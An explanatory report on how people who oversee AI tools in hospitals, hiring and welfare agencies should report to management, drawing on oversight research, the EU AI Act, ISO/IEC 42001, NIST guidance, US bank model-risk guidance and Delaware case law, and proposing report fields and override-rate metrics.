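# Reports from human oversight staff to management: what they should contain and who can act on them

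## What is an oversight report, and who is involved?

In an oversight report, the people who monitor an AI system tell those above them in the organisation what the system did, where they corrected it, and what they could not correct. Hospitals, welfare agencies and employers use AI tools for decisions that can change a person's life, and many of them assign people, called oversight staff or overseers, to catch the tools' mistakes. Overseers can rarely fix everything they find. A radiologist can correct one wrong result, but someone else has to retrain the model or withdraw the tool from the whole hospital, and that person first needs to hear about the problem.

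The recipient of an oversight report is usually a superior, which means anyone with authority over oversight staff, from a line manager to the chief executive. Senior management means the executives who run the organisation, not the board that supervises them. Two organisations are normally involved: the deployer, which uses the AI system, and the provider, which develops it or places it on the market.

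### A layer above the task

The fullest recent definition of oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a preprint by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A colleague who happens to spot an error is not an overseer, because deliberate oversight requires an organisation to give someone the job and train them for it.

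The framework has two main layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people (if any) who do the job with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer sits above the task layer and has its own people, procedures, and often software, such as a warning dashboard. Overseers work in a loop. They watch what comes up from the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch the effects.

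Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer further, into at least three parts:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The overseer stops, changes or overrides an output before it does harm. (An override is an overseer's rejection or correction of an AI output.)
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. Its remedies are slower and larger, such as retraining the model, redesigning the interface or changing how staff use the tool.
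- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

The definition of compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time" is a little odd, because in the paper's own worked cases compliance officers and regulators mostly rely on scheduled audits and incident notices. It makes more sense to read compliance oversight as this slower kind of monitoring.

These layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. They also do not correspond to rank, which matters a great deal when designing a report. In one of the preprint's cases, the real-time overseer is a hiring manager who uses AI scores of recorded job interviews. If a score looks wrong because the software transcribed an applicant's accent badly, she reports it to a technician and to compliance officers. But she answers for filling posts successfully and quickly to her group leader, who has no oversight role in the case.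 Her warnings therefore do not follow her reporting line (the formal route that determines whom a person reports to and who judges that person's work). The framework explains well how information moves between overseers but gives little detail on how it reaches management.

Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden reads the EU's AI Act as allowing an oversight person to be either an employee who uses the system for work or an external third party. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes her talk on the Act and is the report of the 2025 seminar where the framework originated.

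### The hospital example

Another of the preprint's cases, slightly adapted, serves as a running example. A hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage, and moves worrying scans up the queue. It is less accurate when the patient moved in the scanner or recently had surgery, and harmless calcifications can cause errors. A missed bleed may delay referral to a neurosurgeon, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. Frequent false alarms also make everyone who has to check them less attentive.

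| Who | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | One patient's scan and the tool's output for it | Override the output and correct the patient's report |
| Clinical safety officer | Trends across many scans | Study error patterns and judge their clinical effect |
| Radiology governance committee | The evidence on those patterns | Limit the tool to certain patient groups |
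| Clinical lead | Problems serious enough to need a stop | Suspend the tool for the affected conditions, inform the digital health team and report to the vendor |

The radiologist belongs to both layers because she uses the tool and also oversees it. The others do systemic oversight. This report also assumes that the clinical lead is the radiologist's superior and judges her work. It adds a chief executive above the clinical lead and a board above the chief executive, neither of which is in the preprint's case.

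In this hospital, the people who know most about the tool's problems are not the ones who can restrict its use. The radiologist knows exactly what went wrong with the scan in front of her but can do nothing about the next one a colleague reads. The safety officer is best placed to see that something is gradually going wrong but can't turn the tool off. The committee can restrict the tool for hundreds of patients, though it may never look at a scan.

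### Four conditions, and what a superior may lack

Someone can hold any of these jobs without preventing any harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer needs to meet to reduce risk.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that someone can disregard a recommendation and pass the problem on to the provider.
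- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep destroys this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

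Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three requirements together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The argument is conceptual, and they say researchers still have to test how particular working conditions affect the four requirements.

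They wrote with overseers in mind but note that their definition is broad enough to cover many other roles around an AI system. It has some awkward gaps when applied to superiors.

The obvious gap is in epistemic access, and reports exist to fill it. The chief executive does not read head scans, and nearly everything she knows about the tool comes from other people.

Superiors often have a lot of causal power, but not always. Sterz and colleagues warn about "mere observers", who can only watch a risk unfold, and "pseudo-options", which look like ways to intervene but change nothing. A chief executive with a dashboard and no agreed way to halt the tool is a mere observer. If she can order a halt but nobody on the night shift knows how to carry it out, she has a pseudo-option. A formally appointed group can also lack causal power. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection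 authority for the EU's own institutions, describes one such case in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Fitting intentions are harder for a superior to have, because superiors usually have other goals to meet. Sterz and colleagues describe the role conflict of someone who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. Managers always face such conflicts because they are responsible for cost and speed as well as safety. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, management put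 volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

This can happen even without an order from a superior. The same briefing describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

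Self-control has the least to do with rank, because a clinical lead woken at three in the morning is as tired as anyone else would be.

A good report can give a superior information they lack, and it may prompt someone to fix an option that exists in name only. It does little to change the superior's intentions, and if those are bad, better information could well make matters worse.

### Log, report and escalation

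People use the word "reporting" for at least three things that do different jobs.

A system log is an automatic software record of what the system and its users did. Gaube and colleagues, for example, describe air traffic control systems that log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots and to each other. An activity report is a regular account, written by people, of what oversight staff monitored, found, did and could not do. Escalation means passing a problem upwards immediately because it is urgent or because the overseer lacks the power to deal with it.

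Suppose the hospital's tool reads 600 scans in a month and radiologists override 40 of its outputs (the figures are invented). The log records the time, the tool's score and the radiologist's final reading for each scan. The two-page activity report states that there were 40 overrides, that 25 of them were false alarms in patients who had just had surgery, and that the night team had no time to double-check the scans the tool had marked as clear. The escalation is a radiologist's phone call at two in the morning, because the tool has just missed three bleeds in a row on the same scanner. She has already corrected those three reports, but she calls because a different radiologist may read the next patient's scan.

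The published guidance treats the three separately, though not always under these names. In the radiology case, Gaube and colleagues class audit logs as oversight technology and treat formal audit reports and the immediate reporting of discrepancies as separate mechanisms. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has one item for recording and analysing every override and another for periodically reviewing metrics and reporting them to management. A further item covers the need for a formal escalation route, up to senior management where necessary, when two overseers disagree or an overseer disagrees with a high-confidence system output. The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance test.

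None of the three can replace the others. Nobody learns anything from a log until somebody reads it, and Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logging among the ways such tools fail, along with totals that hide clinically meaningful errors. A log can record the overrides that staff made, but it will normally miss the ones they wanted to make but didn't dare to, which only a person can report. The monthly report would have reached the clinical lead weeks too late to deal with the faulty scanner. The chief executive can't tell from a single phone call how often such failures happen.

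A fourth kind of document is the written justification that some organisations might demand after each override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this could backfire, because overseers who doubt that they could explain themselves well may leave a wrong output alone if they know that overriding it means filing a report. They offer no measurements, but the suggestion is plausible, and it is a good reason to distinguish an account of the month's oversight from a demand that overseers defend every decision.

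### Seeing, instructing and acting

What a superior can do with a report depends on their rights, and "access" is too vague a word for these. A right to see covers reports and dashboards, and perhaps the log itself. A right to instruct lets the superior tell overseers what to do. For example, the clinical lead might tell radiologists to ignore the tool for patients who have just had surgery, or might countermand a radiologist's decision to override it. A right to act on the system directly lets the lead change a setting, restore an output or switch the tool off without going through a radiologist.

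One job can combine all three rights. In the air traffic case of Gaube and colleagues, compliance staff may demand evidence, mandate corrections and suspend systems. Just as often, different people hold these rights. For example, a hospital's chief executive can instruct almost anyone there but probably has no login for the CT tool, while an IT technician may have the login but no authority over radiologists.

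The difference between instructing and acting matters because an instruction has to pass through a second person, who then knows about it and can object, refuse or write it down. Direct action is faster, which could matter a lot in an overnight emergency, but it leaves that person out. Which superiors should hold which of these rights is a separate question.

Almost everything that helps a manager fix a failing tool would also help a manager put pressure on the people who found the fault. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers had formal authority to override the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Those managers knew enough about their advisers' work, and had enough power over them, to stop them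 from overriding the algorithm. But if management were shut out, the radiologist would keep correcting the same error night after night, and no one would be able to withdraw the tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers who carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm give only an illusion of control and can end up as scapegoats. The EDPS's checklist calls for figures on overrides to go to management and for staff to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It does not explain how an organisation can keep the reporting from undermining that protection for staff.

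## What do law and standards require?

The EU's AI Act is the main law on human oversight of AI. It obliges organisations to appoint overseers, give them authority and warn outsiders when a system looks dangerous. It does much less to regulate how overseers report to their superiors, which its main articles on oversight leave to each organisation. US bank guidance and company law go further on internal reporting, though regulators and judges developed them mostly for other problems.

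The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices, that are AI systems or rely on one for safety. The hiring manager's interview-scoring software falls under Annex III, and the hospital's CT tool is probably a high-risk medical device.

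### What the system must let overseers do

Article 14 is mostly about design, so its demands fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
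- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot of room. For example, the article doesn't clearly require every overseer to hold all five abilities. The hospital could plausibly let radiologists reject individual outputs and reserve the power to suspend the tool for the clinical lead, provided the lead is also one of the people assigned to oversight. (For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 adds a check by two people.)

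The list does not include reporting problems to anyone. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a tool that lets a radiologist reject a false alarm in one click but gives her no way to report the error to the safety officer.

### What overseers need from their employer

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording, as shown by comparing the European Commission's *Article 26* page with *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

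Article 26 doesn't define "competence", "training", "authority" or "support". These terms overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority provides some causal power, while competence and training help with epistemic access. Support could include having enough colleagues on the night shift. None of the four terms covers the condition of fitting intentions, so a deployer can appoint a trained and fully authorised overseer whose bonus depends on working quickly.

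Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, so the hospital may choose who oversees the tool, whom they report to and how often. But the article preserves this freedom for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, and Article 26(1) separately requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require a radiologist to check every scan that the tool marks as clear, the hospital must have every such scan checked, but it can decide which radiologist does it.

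Many organisations seem to do no more than name someone responsible for oversight. The consultant Abhishek Sharma, drawing on readiness assessments for about a dozen organisations, writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked for evidence of oversight typically point to an organisational chart. He wants to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. When he asks for the escalation path or the threshold for suspending a system, "the room often goes quiet". This is an opinion piece by someone who sells such assessments, and his dozen clients are not a representative sample of European deployers. Still, his list is a sensible reading of what "authority" requires in practice.

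### Can a superior countermand an overseer?

Articles 14, 17, 26 and 27, where such rules would be expected, don't require a deployer's overseers to report to management. They also don't settle whether a superior may overrule an overseer's decision.

Suppose the radiologist rejects the tool's finding of a bleed, and the clinical lead looks at the scan and restores the finding. One could argue that this breaks the Act, because Article 14 requires a system that lets overseers override its outputs and Article 26(2) requires them to have authority. On this argument, the radiologist has little authority if the clinical lead can reverse the override.

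The opposing case is stronger for a single decision like this one. An overseer can have authority without having the final say, and hospitals have long let senior doctors correct junior ones. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise oversight this way. The clinical lead may also be right about the scan, and a rule that made every override final would make the overseer's mistakes final too.

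If management forbids overrides, or routinely reverses them without looking at the cases, the overseers have no authority left and the deployer has probably breached Article 26(2). The Polish job centres where managers prohibited advisers from overriding the algorithm would be hard to defend under this article. Many lesser restrictions are less clear-cut. If a manager requires her approval for each override, or a written defence of every one, it is uncertain whether overseers still have the "necessary" authority until a court rules.

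The Act puts one hard limit on what superiors can order. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when staff use it as instructed. A chief executive who knows of the possible risk and orders staff to keep using the system puts the organisation in breach. Article 26 sets no conditions for a restart, so the organisation has to decide for itself who may switch the system back on and what evidence they need.

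### Whom the deployer must warn

Most of the reporting that Article 26 requires goes outside the deployer's organisation. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, give the provider information for its own monitoring of products already in use. Article 26(5) also requires reports beyond this routine exchange in two situations.

The lower reporting threshold is met when an AI system may present a risk under Article 79(1) of the EU AI Act, which broadly means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) "without undue delay", and suspend use.

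The higher trigger is a serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

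On the night when the CT tool missed three bleeds in a row, the radiologist corrected all three reports, so there was no serious incident if no patient came to harm. But the hospital may have had reason to think the next patient was at risk, and it would then have to suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the regulator. If a fourth bleed went unnoticed and the patient died, the hospital would have to report a serious incident immediately.

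Article 73 sets deadlines in days for providers, and for deployers that can't reach the provider. In the original 2024 text, they must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That text also narrows the duty for medical devices, which have their own incident rules. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 amendments left all of these limits unchanged. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, its serious incident reports now generally go to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

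All of these duties require internal escalation in practice, although Article 26 contains no rule about it. Article 26(5) applies to the hospital as an organisation, but the person who first has "reason to consider" that the tool is dangerous will often be a radiologist on a night shift. The article does not specify whether her knowledge counts as the hospital's immediately or only once a manager hears of it. A careful hospital would assume the former, so it would need a way to get her warning, at any hour, to someone who can suspend the tool and notify the regulator.

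Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Nobody has to read them on a set schedule. If the safety officer reviews error patterns only once a year, the hospital could lawfully have deleted half the year's logs by then.

Article 27 comes closest to regulating internal governance. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including its "arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". The deployer notifies the regulator of the results. A regulator could therefore ask a welfare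 agency why its assessment contains no escalation route. The duty would not apply to the hospital's CT tool if the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Article 27 covers only Annex III systems.

Article 26 also requires police forces and other users of remote biometric identification on recorded material to submit annual reports on its use, but to market surveillance and data-protection authorities rather than to their own management.

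### What providers must write down about their own managers

Providers have a more explicit duty to define management's role. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. It must include procedures for reporting serious incidents and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff" for every part of the quality management system. Providers may implement these requirements in proportion to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. The Act has allowed this since 2024, and the 2026 amendments only added an express mention of start-ups and small and mid-sized companies.

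The draft European standard prEN 18286, issued on 30 October 2025, turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The German technology association VDE says the draft also makes top management responsible for the compliance strategy and defines roles throughout the organisation.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever holds these responsibilities must have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information.

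Article 17 and the code apply only to providers. A hospital that buys its CT tool needs no accountability framework under Article 17, although its managers decide whether radiologists have time to check the output. If the hospital builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider and does need one. The split is understandable, because regulators can demand more paperwork from a few vendors than from thousands of users, but it means the law requires less of the organizations where overseers work.

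### Dates, and guidance that has yet to appear

None of the high-risk duties above applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the interview-scoring software, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, which probably include the CT tool.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed and no longer depend on whether technical standards are ready. It also describes a large exception for high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date, which fall within the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. A private hospital that bought its CT tool in 2026 might therefore use it for years without coming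 under Article 26.

The Commission has promised guidance on what deployers must do. Its list of guidelines planned for 2026, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one on the obligations of providers and deployers. In May the Commission circulated its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover how to tell whether a system is high-risk. In the draft, the Commission leaves obligations to future guidelines and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines on deployers' duties do not seem to have appeared by late November 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

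On 16 November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, so its questions on internal governance could shape reporting lines more than Article 26 does.

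### Management standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST

The details below about the two standards, US bank guidance and Delaware law are unconfirmed, so anyone relying on them should check the current text.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can pay an outside auditor to certify them. The standard requires top managers to give someone the responsibility and authority to report to them on how the AI management system is performing. They must also review the system at planned intervals, looking at monitoring results, audit findings and trends in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), and decide what to change.

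"AI management system" means the organisation's policies and processes, not the software that reads the scans. A hospital could therefore report completed training courses and closed audit findings to its executives without mentioning that the night team lacks time to double-check scans. A good review would catch this, since monitoring results belong on the agenda, but the standard lets the organisation choose what to measure. A separate control, a process through which people can report concerns about AI, is closer to what an overseer needs. The accompanying guidance recommends timely escalation to management and protection from reprisals.

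The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary too and has no certification scheme of its own. It recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication for AI risk and make them clear to everyone involved. It also recommends that executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Other parts cover human oversight and recommend assigning people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

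ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful than NIST's framework for setting up a reporting calendar, because it requires a named function and a recurring review. NIST's framework gives better guidance on who should be able to turn the system off. Neither sets a deadline for a warning to reach an executive, or specifies what happens when the executive disagrees with the warning.

### Reporting to a bank's board

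Banks have depended on statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have thought harder than most about who should be told when a model fails. The classic US text is SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. We have not confirmed what has since replaced or amended it, so we use it here as an example of detailed reporting, not as a statement of what banks must do today.

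Under SR 11-7, the board and senior management set a bank-wide approach to model risk. Senior management regularly reports to the board on significant risk from individual models and from all models combined, and on whether staff are following policy. Combined risk matters because models that each look tolerable may share the same faulty data. Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works and report their findings to senior management and the board.

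The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which requires a model's critics to have incentives to find fault, the competence to do it and enough influence to get something changed. Influence comes partly from explicit authority and partly from the support of senior managers. Staff who validate models should be able to take their findings to higher levels, and those who control model risk should be able to restrict a model's use. Under the guidance, a high rate of overrides can be a sign that the model needs rebuilding.

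This guidance covers who should tell whom much more fully than Article 26 of the AI Act does. US agencies have stated that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, but an examiner can still press a bank over weak risk management. Hospitals have no comparable examiner reading their reports on AI tools.

### When directors and officers can be liable

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. This duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 ruling about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it produces.

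In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in company law to win on. A board that receives a mediocre quarterly report on its AI systems, asks a few questions and reaches the wrong conclusion is very unlikely to be liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who ate ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass such results on. The supreme court let the case proceed, stressing that food safety was central to an ice-cream company's business. By analogy, a company that sells diagnostic AI would be unwise to leave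 its board with no way to learn of missed diagnoses, while a retailer with an unreliable chatbot faces much less legal risk.

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers, the senior executives who run a company. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area and must deal with red flags or report them upwards. They may also need to report an especially serious red flag outside their area. Officers breach the duty only if they act in bad faith. That March the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors, finding that they had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

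The McDonald's ruling is about executives and doesn't make a radiologist liable for failing to alert her boss. It matters in practice once a warning has reached an officer, who can't consciously ignore it. If a middle manager doesn't pass the warning on, the officer above may honestly not know about it, which is usually a good defence unless the company had no real reporting system.

In the table, an asterisk marks rows whose details are unconfirmed.

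| Source | What must be reported | To whom | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5): risk | A system that may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5): serious incident | Death, serious harm and the other listed outcomes | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities | Law, from the same dates |
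| AI Act, Article 27 | Results of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Market surveillance authority | Law for certain deployers, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 17 | No set internal report, but a written account of management and staff responsibilities | Kept in the provider's quality management system | Law for providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001* | Performance of the AI management system | Top management | Voluntary, with optional certification |
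| NIST AI Risk Management Framework* | No set report, but documented lines of communication on AI risk | People and teams across the organisation | Voluntary |
| SR 11-7 (2011)* | Significant model risk, singly and combined, and compliance with policy | Board of directors | Supervisory guidance, current status unconfirmed |
| *Caremark* and later rulings* | Information on legal compliance and central business risks | Board of directors | Case law for Delaware companies, with liability only for bad faith |
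| McDonald's ruling (2023)* | Red flags that an officer does not resolve | More senior officers or the board | Case law for officers of Delaware companies, with liability only for bad faith |

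## What should an activity report contain?

None of the rules above prescribes a form for an internal report on AI oversight, so each organisation has to design its own. A useful test for any field is whether a superior might act differently after reading it. The hospital's report on its CT tool should therefore include the number of scans that nobody had time to check, rather than the total processed by itself, because the clinical lead could respond by adding a radiologist to the night shift or using the tool for fewer patients.

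The nine fields in the table draw on guidance about AI oversight and on research into older hospital software. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested the full set.

| Field | What overseers record | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled and share reviewed | Outputs the tool produced, and how many a person really checked | Whether to add staff or give the tool fewer cases |
| Alerts | Warnings from the tool and from monitoring software, next to earlier periods | Whether to investigate a change in the tool or its surroundings |
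| Overrides, halts and escalations | The number of each, with reasons | Whether to restrict, repair or retrain the tool |
| Results of later checks | Errors found by re-checking overrides and accepted outputs | Whether oversight catches enough errors |
| Near misses | Errors that someone caught before they did harm, and how | Whether to add a safeguard |
| Workload and time per case | Queue length, staffing and typical review time, by shift | Whether to change rotas or deadlines |
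| Faults in the oversight tools | Dashboards, logs or stop buttons that failed | What to repair, and how far to trust the other fields |
| Requests refused or unanswered | What overseers asked for, when, and the reply | Whether to reconsider a refusal or chase an answer |
| Decisions now needed | The choice, who must make it and by when | The decision itself |

### Getting the fields right

The report should define "reviewed" strictly. If a radiologist opens a scan, sees that the tool has marked it as clear and moves on, she has not reviewed it, though the log will show that she opened it. The report should count such scans separately.

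Workload figures help a superior judge whether the reviews were real. The preprint *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It addresses cases where outsiders can easily produce more and more material, which fits job applications better than head scans, but a short-staffed night shift can also have more scans than it can handle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers software that AI models write and test, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue. A hospital should split these figures by shift, since a comfortable monthly median can hide very rushed nights.

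Alert counts mean little without a note of what else changed. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that warnings in electronic health records malfunction frequently and that the same causes recur, including software upgrades and updates to drug and diagnosis codes. Some alerts fire for reasons unrelated to the patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency department alert that went off when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Most alerts of this kind follow hand-written rules, so these findings apply only partly to AI tools. Still, Gaube and colleagues list software updates among the signals to watch in their head-CT case, along with alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT tickets and unusual processing times.

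Overrides need a fixed definition too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined how doctors reacted to warnings about prescriptions. Many doctors appeared to accept a warning and then ordered the same drug again, so the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A radiologist might similarly accept the tool's output and correct her report the next morning. If the hospital starts counting such corrections as overrides in March, its override rate will rise that month even though radiologists are working as before.

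A short list of near misses can mean that few happened or that few people reported them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about complaints from people affected by AI decisions, who may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. Overseers may fail to report near misses for the same reasons.

Managers are more likely to want to drop the field for refused and unanswered requests than any other. It shows a superior whether a problem is new or whether someone asked for help months ago and didn't get it. If the report says only that the night team had no time to double-check scans, the clinical lead may tell the team to be more careful, even though she or her predecessor had already turned down the extra radiologist who would have solved the problem.

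### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of all outputs that overseers override. It is easy to calculate because the log contains all the necessary data, but it is a poor measure of how well the overseers are doing.

Suppose that two teams of radiologists each receive 2,000 outputs from the CT tool in a month, of which 100 are wrong. (All the hospital figures from here on are invented, and they replace the smaller ones used earlier.)

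| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 38 | 78 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 1,862 | 1,822 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The formulas are:

- Override rate = all overridden outputs ÷ all outputs
- Hit rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs
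- False-alarm rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs

The false-alarm rate here measures the radiologists' mistakes, not the tool's own false alarms. When the tool reports bleeding in a healthy patient, its output counts as wrong, and a radiologist who rejects it is credited with a hit.

Both teams override 98 outputs, but team A catches three times as many errors as team B. Most of team B's overrides replace a correct output with a wrong one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". This check works well for identifying people who approve everything, but it would miss team B's problem because the team's 4.9% override rate is so close to the tool's 5% error rate.

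Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two better measures. Psychologists use it to separate how well people can tell a signal from noise from how willing they are to say that they have seen one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

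d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For team A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 2.3. For team B, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.041) is −1.74, which gives about 0.9. A d′ of zero would mean that the overseers override correct outputs just as often as wrong ones. The formula assumes that the evidence of error follows two normal curves of equal spread, which is never exactly true, so the second decimal place isn't worth arguing about.

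A low hit rate can also come from a strict criterion, where overseers want a lot of evidence before they override anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that poor sensitivity and a badly placed criterion need opposite remedies. It tested language models that check other AI systems' work, not people, and found that they kept catching errors but began to reject correct work more often. Radiologists with poor sensitivity might need training, clearer images or more time, while those with a badly placed criterion need better guidance on when to override.

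Team B's main problem is sensitivity. If the clinical lead told its members to override more often and their sensitivity stayed at 0.9, they would have to override about 26% of correct outputs to match team A's hit rate. That is roughly 490 correct results a month, compared with 38 for team A.

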